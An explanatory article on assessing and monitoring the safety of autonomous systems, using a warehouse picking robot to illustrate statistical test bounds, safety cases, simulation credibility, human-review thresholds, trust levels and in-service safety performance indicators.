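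A single violation in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, or eight violations a day. The test plan has to fix in advance the number of trials and what happens after a violation. Otherwise, the evaluators might blame bad luck and restart the count until they had 3,000 clean picks in a row. A robot that commits a violation once in every 1,000 picks would eventually pass such a test, after about 19,000 picks on average, which is less than four days' work at 5,000 picks a day.

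### Trials that resemble the work

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. Suppose the 3,000 trials used only 30 different cartons, each picked 100 times. If the danger depends mostly on the carton, say because a few have a weak base, the evaluators have effectively tested only 30 cases. Under the rule, nearly 10% of cartons could then still be dangerous. Real trials usually fall between full independence and this extreme. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that successive decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor may be linked, so independence is an approximation at best.

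The trials must also represent the robot's work. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes an operating domain as a probability distribution over situations, because the chance of failure depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on which ones are possible. In the paper's example, adverse situations make up 14% of a city's driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer, so the same car on the same roads could have two different failure rates. For the warehouse robot, the evaluators should draw cartons and shelf positions at random from real orders across all shifts, and leave out any cartons that the developers used to tune the robot.

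Even when the sample is representative, the robot may do worse on some cartons than its overall success rate suggests. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 trials used cartons over 7 kg, and these accounted for 15 of the 60 safe failures. The robot's safe-success rate would be 95% with heavy cartons and 98.3% with lighter ones. If heavy cartons later rose from 10% to 40% of orders, the overall rate would fall to 97% without any change in the robot, and people would have to move about 150 cartons a day instead of 100.

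Splitting the results also weakens the evidence about violations. With no violations in 300 heavy picks, the upper bound for heavy cartons alone is 1%, compared with 0.1% overall. If someone walked into the aisle unannounced in 150 of the trials, the bound for those encounters is 2%. That bound matters more than the overall one because nobody is close enough to be hurt during most of the robot's picks. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on safety arguments for automated vehicles, distinguishes "global" acceptance criteria from scenario-based ones. A summary needs both, and the evaluators should choose the important conditions before the trials so that each condition gets enough trials.

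Failure records have to list dangerous errors separately from merely inconvenient ones. If a log records only that the robot's person detector was wrong four times, an assessor can't tell whether the robot stopped for shadows, which is a nuisance, or failed to stop for people, which could cause injuries. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that failure records without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Labeling an event correctly can also be difficult. If the robot brakes and nobody is hurt, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether the braking was necessary.

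### How many miles to prove a car safe?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 92 million miles or so. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, 275 million miles, without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

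That was the best case, because it assumed no fatalities. To estimate a fatality rate near the human level to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Google's test fleet, which then had 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A few million miles could provide useful evidence about injuries and crashes, which are more frequent than fatalities.

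Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Their calculation is now mainly of historical interest for the largest operators, because commercial fleets such as Waymo's have since built up long crash records. But the fleets built those records only after the decision to deploy them, so a company with a new vehicle still has the same problem before its first deployment.

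### Adding what evaluators already know

The rule of three uses only the trial results. Engineers may also have thoroughly checked a simple, separate circuit that cuts power to the warehouse robot's arm when someone comes close. Bayesian inference can take such knowledge into account. It starts with a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible violation rate is before the trials, and updates it with the results.

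However, nobody can justify a complete prior for a rate that may be one in a million, and when there are few or no failures to count, the answer depends heavily on the prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assessors need to state only their confidence, θ, that the system already meets an engineering goal, ε, together with the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. The method considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit *p* is at least

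θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

provided that the limit is less strict than the goal. In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal, and a bad one is only just over the limit, so that a clean record does as little as possible to tell them apart.

Suppose the engineers designed the warehouse robot for at most one violation in 10,000 picks, and the criterion is one in 1,000. After 3,000 picks without a violation, the formula gives:

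| Confidence before the trials that the robot meets its goal | Minimum confidence afterwards that it meets the criterion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Here, confidence means the probability that the rate is within the limit. The rule of three shows only that a robot over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record, which is not the same probability.

Zhao and colleagues compared the number of fatality-free miles their method requires for driverless cars with RAND's figure of 275 million. Their method required 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million given only 10% prior confidence.

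Prior confidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed, which gives developers a motive to exaggerate that confidence. Zhao's group suggest basing it on similar systems that passed the same kind of verification, using the fraction that later proved as safe as intended. However, a new type of robot may have few comparable predecessors. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how much failure-free testing is done.

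After a failure, the method also requires more miles than an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. With one fatality and a claimed rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles, it requires 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while the ordinary calculation requires 1.15 billion.

### Four kinds of evidence

The trials and the check of the power circuit are different kinds of evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes four, each with its own limit:

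| Evidence | What it supports | Where it stops | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | A property that follows from an explicit model | The model or its assumptions are wrong | A proof that the arm stops in time, given its speed, load and braking force |
| Statistical | A probability or rate | The sample does not match the work | At most 0.1% violations per pick |
| Empirical | Behaviour that people observed in controlled tests | Conditions that nobody tested | The robot's response when an engineer disconnects a camera |
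| Operational | Behaviour in real use | Situations that have not occurred, or that nobody reported | Drops and near misses in the site's records |

A formal proof can cover every possible position of a robot arm, including millions that no trial would reach, but a proof that assumes new brakes does not apply to worn ones. Statistical evidence from trials needs no model of the brakes, because wear affects the results directly, but it applies only to brakes as worn as those in the trials.

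Only some trials can provide both statistical and empirical evidence. Evaluators often test difficult cases on purpose, for example by placing a carton at the very edge of the gripper's reach or adding a network delay. These tests are good for finding faults, but evaluators cannot include them in the 3,000 trials because the failure rate would then reflect their choice of difficult cases rather than a normal day's work.

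Operational records are the most realistic evidence, but according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, an absence of recorded harm may be due to limited exposure, cautious use or chance. If the attendants have learned to keep well away from the robot, a year without injuries is weak evidence of what would happen to a newcomer.

The evidence is stronger when different kinds make up for each other's limits. For example, the proof of the stopping distance could use the longest braking time measured in physical trials, while service records show whether the brakes are getting slower. Adding the four kinds into one score would hide these connections, and the survey advises against it.

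### What makes a simulation credible

Simulation can provide far more trials than a warehouse, and it can include people walking under a falling carton without endangering anyone. If a simulated robot made a million picks without a violation, the rule of three would bound its violation rate at three per million picks. That bound applies to the real robot only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes violations in the warehouse.

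*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists physics, sensing, contact, delays, human behaviour and equipment failures among the parts of a simulator that evaluators have to check against physical results. A simulator that renders cartons perfectly could still get the friction of the cardboard wrong, which would make its predictions about dropped cartons unreliable.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the system's actual software in the simulator where practical, and comparing both the averages and the spread of simulated and live results. If real stopping distances vary between 20 and 60 cm and simulated ones between 38 and 42 cm, the averages may be the same even though the simulator doesn't reproduce the dangerous stops. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so a simulation that runs faster may no longer represent it.

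For the warehouse robot, the evaluators could repeat a few hundred of the physical trials in the simulator, with the same cartons, shelves and lighting. They should check that the robot fails on the same picks and for the same reasons. Matching failure rates of 2% would be a coincidence if the real gripper slipped and the simulated camera missed the carton. Ideally, they would then use the simulator to predict the results of new physical trials before running them, because developers can adjust a simulator until it matches results they already know.

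A simulator that passes these checks is credible for the behaviour they covered. If the physical trials never included contact with a person, the simulated contacts cannot be compared with real ones. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

### The warehouse robot's criterion lines

A useful criterion line gives the measure, the threshold fixed in advance, the result, its uncertainty, the sample and the conditions. It should also state whether the evidence establishes the criterion. For the warehouse robot, the lines could look like this, with each uncertainty given as a one-sided bound at 95% confidence:

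| Measure | Threshold | Result and sample | Uncertainty | Conditions | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | At least 97% | 2,940 of 3,000 (98%) | At least 97.5% | All permitted cartons, aisles 1 to 6, attendant within 20 m | Yes |
| Safe success with heavy cartons | At least 90% | 285 of 300 (95%) | At least 92% | Over 7 kg and up to 10 kg, shelves below 1.2 m | Yes |
| Unacceptable violations | At most 0.1% of picks | 0 in 3,000 | At most 0.1% | Same mix of orders and people as in the trials | Yes |
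| Violations when someone walks in | At most 1% of entries | 0 in 150 | At most 2% | One person, unannounced | **No** |
| Violations in a year of service | At most one | 0 in 3,000 picks | Up to about five a day | 5,000 picks a day | **No** |

A vendor would be most tempted to leave out the last two rows, since the robot did nothing wrong in either. About 150 more trials could settle the question about people walking in, provided that none produced a violation. Trials alone cannot settle the yearly limit, because the evaluators cannot run the 5.5 million picks needed before the robot enters service. Any case for meeting that limit has to rely partly on the power circuit, the robot's speed and force limits, and the rules that keep people out of its way.

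## How do the evidence and its assumptions lead to a decision?

The warehouse robot met three of its five criteria. The other two, about people walking in and violations over a year of service, are still open. The operator can't decide whether to switch the robot on just by counting the criteria it met, because the open ones may matter more and every result depends on conditions that the trials did not test, such as how fast people walk.

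### One branch of a safety case

The safety case, the structured argument behind the summary, sets out these dependencies. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. In their notation, a *claim* asserts something about the system, *evidence* gives the facts, and an *argument* explains why the facts justify the claim. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so writers divide it into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support or refute. Any claim they assert without justification becomes an assumption.

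With invented figures, one small branch for the warehouse robot could look like this:

- Top claim: the robot is sufficiently safe when it moves sealed cartons in aisles 1 to 6.
  - Sub-claim: if someone walks in, the arm stops before that person is within 1.5 m of it.
    - Sub-claim: the safety sensor detects a person at least 3 m from the arm. Evidence: 150 unannounced entries.
    - Sub-claim: the arm then stops within 0.5 seconds and moves no more than 0.6 m. Evidence: braking tests at full speed with the heaviest permitted carton.
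    - Assumption: nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
    - Assumption: the brakes are no more worn than in the tests.

The argument is simple arithmetic. In half a second, a person at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 m. If the arm happens to be swinging towards that person, the remaining distance is

3 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.6 m

which is just enough. Someone hurrying at 2 metres per second covers 1 m, which leaves 1.4 m, and the robot commits a violation although its sensor and brakes worked exactly as they did in the tests. The claim therefore depends on the walking speed as much as on the test results.

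The step from the lower claims to the higher one also needs a justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. Here the side claim would have to be that everyone approaches from more than 3 m away. That is false if a worker is kneeling behind a shelf when the attendant starts the robot, so the branch needs another sub-claim about checking the aisle before starting the robot.

### SACE and AMLAS

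SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, provides reusable argument patterns for a complete autonomous system, so writers do not have to invent this structure for each machine. Its eight stages run alongside development and cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification.

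SACE splits its top claim into one that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and one that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The branch about people walking in belongs to the first claim. The second would cover the robot's behaviour when a forklift tears down the loading-door curtain and low sun blinds a camera. The patterns also mark where writers must justify their confidence in an item such as the list of hazards, because an argument that deals with every listed hazard proves little if the list is incomplete.

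AMLAS is a companion method for a single machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: defining the scope, setting the component's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. In the paper's example, a road-sign detector might read a 30 mph sign as 60 mph, or recognise a sign but misjudge its position, so that the car stops on a motorway for a sign meant only for vehicles leaving it. AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system because the harm an error does depends on the rest of the vehicle and on the road.

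Both methods have gaps for a warehouse operator. Paterson and colleagues focus mainly on conventional models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not on generative models. AMLAS would therefore suit software that finds cartons in an image better than a vision-language-action model that moves the arm. SACE covers only the work before deployment and assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues describe defining this as extremely challenging because it involves public attitudes to risk, trade-offs between new risks and benefits, and ethics.

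### Shortening the case without losing a condition

The branch about people walking in might fill forty pages of drawings and test records, and the decision-maker needs a line or two of it. A careless writer would put "the arm stops before anyone gets within 1.5 m". That version omits the walking speed and the brake wear, and it hides the fact that 150 entries are too few to establish the criterion. A better version is only slightly longer:

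> When a person approaches at up to 1.6 m/s, the arm stops before they are within 1.5 m of it (entry trials P-04, braking tests B-12). This assumes the brakes are no more worn than they were in the tests. Violations could still occur in as many as 2% of entries, and the limit is 1%.

The writer can check a shortened line by imagining each condition in the branch failing in turn. If a failure would make the line false and the line contains no warning of this, the writer has to put that condition back. The writer can leave out the make of the stopwatch and the date of the tests if the reference leads to a document that records them.

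Several lines of an evidence summary may depend on the same assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends showing which assumptions the pieces of evidence share, and warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure. Suppose the circuit that cuts the arm's power and the software that slows the robot near people use the same sensor. Their two lines in the summary would look like separate protections, but a dirty lens could disable both, so each line should name the shared sensor.

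### Arguing for what one already believes

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. The main objection to safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. For example, an engineer who trusts the warehouse robot may blame a late detection on an awkward test volunteer, and may never think of testing a person in dark clothing.

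Readers of the case can adopt the same attitude. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that a safety case can lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it, when they should be challenging it. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in reply why civil aviation's designated engineering representatives, who check designs on the regulator's behalf, do not suffer badly from the same bias. His question is a fair reason to doubt that safety cases are unusually prone to this bias, but it does not show that they are free of it.

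The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, examined the safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

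According to a passage in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, blamed a culture of "paper safety", including excessive length, routine outsourcing and a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft. The Haddon-Cave review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least direct the writers' attention to what could go wrong.

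We cannot tell from one badly made safety case how often confirmation bias occurs. But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the use of safety cases and all helped to write SACE, accept the risk as a credible criticism. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only produce a safety case at the end of development.

### Recording the case against

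One remedy is to include counter-arguments in the case. Bloomfield and colleagues call these *defeaters* and distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log of the arm moving with someone 1.2 m away. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, if all the volunteers in the 150 entry trials wore reflective vests, the claim about detecting people may still be true, but the trials give little reason to believe it for people in ordinary clothes.

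Writers can then run trials without vests, or narrow the claim to people who wear them. If they do neither, the doubt stays in the case and they must report it in the summary. They can also use unresolved doubts to help decide what to monitor in service. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a full counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They tried out their templates in two workshops with people from the defence ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

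Combining the remaining doubts into one level of confidence is harder. Bloomfield and colleagues regard this calculation as a research topic. In many situations, they expect engineers to judge whether each doubt is still significant. That judgement is open to the same bias, so someone other than the writers should make it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* finds independent evaluation most important where developers choose the test scenarios or interpret ambiguous results.

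The Nimrod case shows that assessors need to be independent in practice as well as in name. An assessor for the warehouse robot should be able to read the raw logs, choose some of the trials and send objections to the decision-maker without the developers editing them. Hiring an outside firm just to check that every section of the document is complete would add paperwork without improving the assessment.

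### From evidence to an action

Even an honest, well-reviewed case may not tell the operator what to do next. In October 2026, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, proposed an "observable evidence standard" that assigns each result a status and each status a default action. They designed it for software that plans orders and stock, where a company wants to know whether a new component deserves to stay:

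| Status | Evidence | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The component had no meaningful chance to act. | Give it no credit and reconsider its purpose. |
| Operationally equivalent | Plans and relevant outcomes stayed the same. | Keep the simpler system, unless another goal justifies the addition. |
| Supported | The benefit was stable within the stated scope. | Begin monitored acceptance tests or a phased deployment. |
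| Conditional | The benefit appeared only in identifiable conditions. | Restrict use to those conditions and keep the old method as a fallback. |
| Unresolved | The evidence was insufficient, conflicting or imprecise. | Collect more, redesign the component or defer the decision. |

Any of these statuses can carry a risk flag, which marks a harmful result that meets a criterion fixed before the evaluation. The flag calls for a narrower scope, safeguards, a manual override, monitoring and a way to undo the change. Reporting the flag separately from the status prevents a good average from hiding the harm.

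Xu and colleagues tested the standard by replaying three public sets of retail sales data. One planning policy had lower average costs than its predecessor, but a control rule inside it changed only 15 of 681 plans and accounted for almost none of the reduction. Another component, which planned several periods ahead, helped in several settings with long delivery times but raised costs by 7.6% in one setting with tight capacity. It received the status "conditional" and a risk flag. The recommendation was to try it only on eligible products with long delivery times and to keep the simpler method elsewhere.

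For the warehouse robot, the overall safe-success criterion would count as supported. Heavy cartons would be conditional, since the trials used only low shelves, and people walking in would be unresolved. The unresolved result would carry no risk flag, because nobody saw a violation. This is a weakness when the statuses are applied to safety, because the flag marks only harm that the evaluation found, and a rare and severe harm may not have had time to appear. Deferring a decision in stock planning usually loses a company some money, but an unresolved activity near a moving arm should stay forbidden until the missing evidence is available.

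No one has tested the standard on robots or on safety decisions, and Xu and colleagues still want it validated in live work. It is useful for an evidence summary because "conditional" and "unresolved" each lead to a definite action, so the decision-maker is not limited to yes or no.

### How much human review does a target require?

Many systems are good enough for use only if a person checks some of their work. READY, a method the AI company Scale AI published in September 2026, calculates how much checking a given reliability target requires. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. One of the questions is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searches the records, answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states how confident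 it is. Under READY's rule, a hospital would accept answers at or above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician.

The reliability of the system and the clinicians together is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the accuracy of those answers, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinicians get right. A higher threshold usually makes the accepted answers more accurate but sends more work to the clinicians.

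The researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 of the cases, picking the one that required the least review while beating the target by five percentage points. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower end of its estimate, at 95% confidence, reached the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the frozen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it, because a threshold that barely meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on another.

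For a target of 76%, four of the systems show the range of outcomes:

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | **No** |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90% | 90% | Only with every case reviewed |

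GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are nearly equal in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 would give the clinicians about a third more work. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it kept were correct, so its combined reliability was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or roughly 86%. GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its best estimate was above the target, but its lower bound was not. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement on the first set of cases.

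The 0.90 in that calculation comes from Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, which the study did not measure. In this study, the assumption also capped the combined reliability at 90%, because the answers accepted without review were less than 90% accurate at every observed threshold. When the researchers lowered the assumed rate to 80% and repeated the analysis over all their targets, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%.

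Some systems depend on the assumption much more than others. With its threshold fixed, Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians got only 68% of the referred cases right, while GPT-5.6-Luna would need them to get 89% right. The true figure could easily be below 90%, because the referred cases are likely to be the hard ones and clinicians may rely too much on the system's answer. Before using such a result, a hospital should measure its clinicians' accuracy on the cases the system actually refers.

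The warehouse robot also relies on people, who move the roughly 100 cartons a day that it cannot. A clinician can correct an audit before anyone acts on it, but reviewing a pick afterwards cannot undo the harm if a carton hits someone. An attendant who steps in during a pick also changes the rest of that pick. Chatrath and colleagues recognise that in such cases evaluators cannot replay old records with a new threshold, and have to run or simulate each way of supervising the system. Their clinical study covered only review after the work was complete.

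### Levels T0 to T5

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* condenses the whole assessment into a level from T0 to T5. A higher level means a broader or better-supported claim, not a more intelligent robot:

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim about deployment. The system may have impressive demonstrations. |
| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace, under continuous human supervision. |
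| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over. |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions. The system must notice when it should no longer continue, and recover or ask for help in time. |
| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills. The system handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without an immediate human response. |
| T5 | A claim that the operator keeps valid while tasks, models and conditions change, by repeatedly checking what the evidence still justifies. |

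Assessors look at five dimensions: capability, safety and residual risk, the dependability of the physical system, the strength of the evidence, and how people govern the system in use. The system's level cannot exceed the level of its least adequately supported safety-critical dimension. If a robot's capability and hardware merited T4 but its governance supported only T2 because nobody had a working procedure for incidents, the robot would be at T2. Averaging the dimensions would give a higher level and hide the missing procedure. Eide and Holt's proposal for care robots has a similar rule.

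The warehouse robot's task resembles the survey's example of T3, but the unresolved criterion for people walking in prevents a T3 claim for aisles that people may enter. A narrower claim, for aisles that are closed while the arm has power, might still reach T3. The level applies to the claim, so the same machine can have different levels in different aisles.

Two careful assessors could disagree about these ratings, because the survey leaves thresholds to each field's standards and doesn't specify which of the five dimensions are safety-critical. Until such standards exist, a level is useful as a heading for the summary, but the decision should rest on the details listed under it.

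### Who accepts the remaining risk

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the precautions. Somebody has to judge whether the benefit of using the robot justifies this risk, and answer for that judgement, because no status or level makes the risk acceptable. If nobody is named, it may turn out that no organisation takes responsibility. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how responsibility for managing the risks of AI agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can ensure safety alone.

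For the warehouse, the operator's site director is the natural choice because they control the staffing, layout and working hours and can stop the robot. The vendor remains responsible for the robot's design and for reporting test results honestly, but it cannot decide how many people work in the aisles.

The person who writes the evidence summary should not also be the one who accepts the risk, even if they are scrupulous and know the robot best. By the time the summary is ready, they have already judged every remaining doubt to be tolerable, or they would have kept working on it, so their signature adds no second judgement. They may also have a deadline or a bonus that depends on approval.

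The director also has a motive to approve the robot, which is there to save money, and knows less about its sensors. This is why the assessor's objections go straight to the director and are kept on record with the decision. The pickers should also have a chance to comment, because they bear most of the risk and are the most likely to know, for example, that someone runs through aisle 4 at the end of every shift.

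### The warehouse robot's decision lines

The director can now go through the claims one at a time. With the invented results from the trials, the entries could read:

| Claim and status | Evidence and assumptions | Remaining doubt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 97% safe success: *supported* | 3,000 trials; orders stay similar to those in the trials | People still have to move about 100 cartons a day | Permit, with monitoring |
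| Heavy cartons: *conditional* | 300 trials on shelves below 1.2 m | No trials on higher shelves | Permit on low shelves; people move the rest |
| At most 1% violations when someone walks in: *unresolved* | 150 entries and braking tests; approach at up to 1.6 m/s; brakes as in the tests | Rate could be 2%; nobody tested running or two people at once | Lock the aisles while the arm has power; run 150 more entry trials |
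| At most one violation a year: *unresolved* | Power circuit, speed and force limits, locked aisles | Trials before deployment cannot settle it | Accept for three months with the aisles locked, then review |

With the aisles locked, the arm loses power and work stops each time someone opens a gate to fetch a carton that the robot could not grip. A hundred such stops a day, at three minutes each, would take five hours, so the attendant would have to collect the cartons in a few planned rounds. The gates and their switches are also new equipment, and the director should see test results for them before signing.

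## How is each claim turned into something to monitor?

The site director approved the warehouse robot assuming that its brakes would be no more worn than in the tests, orders would stay similar to those in the trials, and the aisles would stay locked while the arm had power. Any of these assumptions could become false within weeks without an accident to reveal it. Someone therefore has to keep checking a measurement for each assumption and know what reading requires action.

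Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose working through the safety case to choose what to monitor, rather than monitoring whatever the machine already records. The robot may record its motor temperatures every second, for example, even though no claim in the summary depends on them and several depend on the brakes.

### From a claim to a trigger

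In their method, engineers take each element of the safety case in turn, whether a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence, and ask what could foreseeably defeat it in service. They write the answer as a *challenge claim* and name the *counter-evidence* that would show the challenge to be true. This is similar to looking for defeaters before deployment, except that the challenges are still hypothetical. For each item of counter-evidence, the engineers then define:

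- the *monitor*, which is the thing to observe;
- the *criterion*, which is the measure they will judge it by;
- the *trigger*, which is the reading or event that counts as counter-evidence and starts a defined response.

The paper's example is a driverless car with a component that detects objects. One claim is that this component meets its safety requirement. The challenge is that its performance on the road does not meet the requirement, and the counter-evidence would be measurements of that performance. The engineers therefore monitor the number of pedestrians that the fleet fails to detect. The criterion is the number of misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate more than 10% above the one in the test results. Four of the paper's nine examples show how varied the monitors can be:

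| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the test rate |
| Observations of the operating context | Camera images from driving inside the ODD | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features | Images outside the test distribution |
| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
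| Update to the detection software | Software version | Any change to the detection software | An unapproved version is running |

The other five cover changes to the vehicle, software bug reports, incident reports from operators, camera drift and lidar status. Several of the nine need no sensor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count records and procedures as monitors, so a logbook of brake inspections would qualify as long as one person keeps it up to date and another reads it.

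The 10% margin is specific to the example. The car had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so the trigger could sit above the test result and still be within the requirement. Suppose the requirement allows 30 misses per 1,000 miles and the tests found 20. The trigger is then 22, and engineers can investigate while the car is still well inside its limit. If the tests had found 29, a 10% margin would put the trigger at about 32, which is already too many. (Whether a rise from 20 to 23 is real or just chance is a statistical question.)

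Missed pedestrians are also hard to count because the detector does not log them. Someone has to find them by comparing the detector's output with another sensor's or by reviewing recordings.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call for an impact assessment whenever a trigger fires, covering every branch of the safety case that refers to that trigger. If the engineers find that another sensor made up for the shortfall, that the conditions were very unusual, or that they set the trigger wrongly, they record the reason in the safety case as a rebuttal. Without a rebuttal, they have to act.

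The method gives a reason for each monitor, and an assessor can check whether any claim lacks a monitor. But it can only find challenges that somebody foresees, so a hazard missing from the safety case will have no monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated the method on a simplified example and left its evaluation, including case studies by independent engineers, to later work.

One assumption in the warehouse robot's safety case is that the brakes are no more worn than they were in the tests. The challenge is that they have worn since, and the counter-evidence would be a longer stopping time. The monitor could be a daily braking test at full speed with a 10 kg carton. The safety case requires the arm to stop within 0.5 seconds, so a trigger of 0.45 seconds would leave some time to replace the brakes.

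### Safety performance indicators

Engineers of driverless vehicles call this kind of measurement a *safety performance indicator* (SPI). The term comes from UL 4600, a standard for building and evaluating the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It added trucks to the standard's scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard's committee scheduled a discussion of further proposals, including an annex with an example safety case, for April 2026, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The standard does not cover robots with an attendant, but its definition of an SPI is still useful.

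A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in a safety case. Its values must be measured rather than calculated. Koopman and Kane (2021) explain why each part is necessary in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. Whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on how well the vehicle's other sensors compensate, so the metric needs a threshold that accounts for them. A metric that supports no safety claim, such as how smoothly a car takes corners, is an ordinary performance indicator. In the warehouse, picks per hour is an ordinary indicator, but the number of times the arm moves with a gate open could be an SPI.

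An SPI also differs from an onboard safety monitor, which can stop the machine. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident in one car does not show whether the fleet has exceeded that rate, as Koopman and Kane point out. Someone has to look at the whole fleet's history. The same applies to the warehouse robot's limit of one violation a year. One robot needs years to provide useful evidence, but a vendor with 200 such robots would collect as many picks in about two days as one robot does in a year, although differences between sites may affect the rate.

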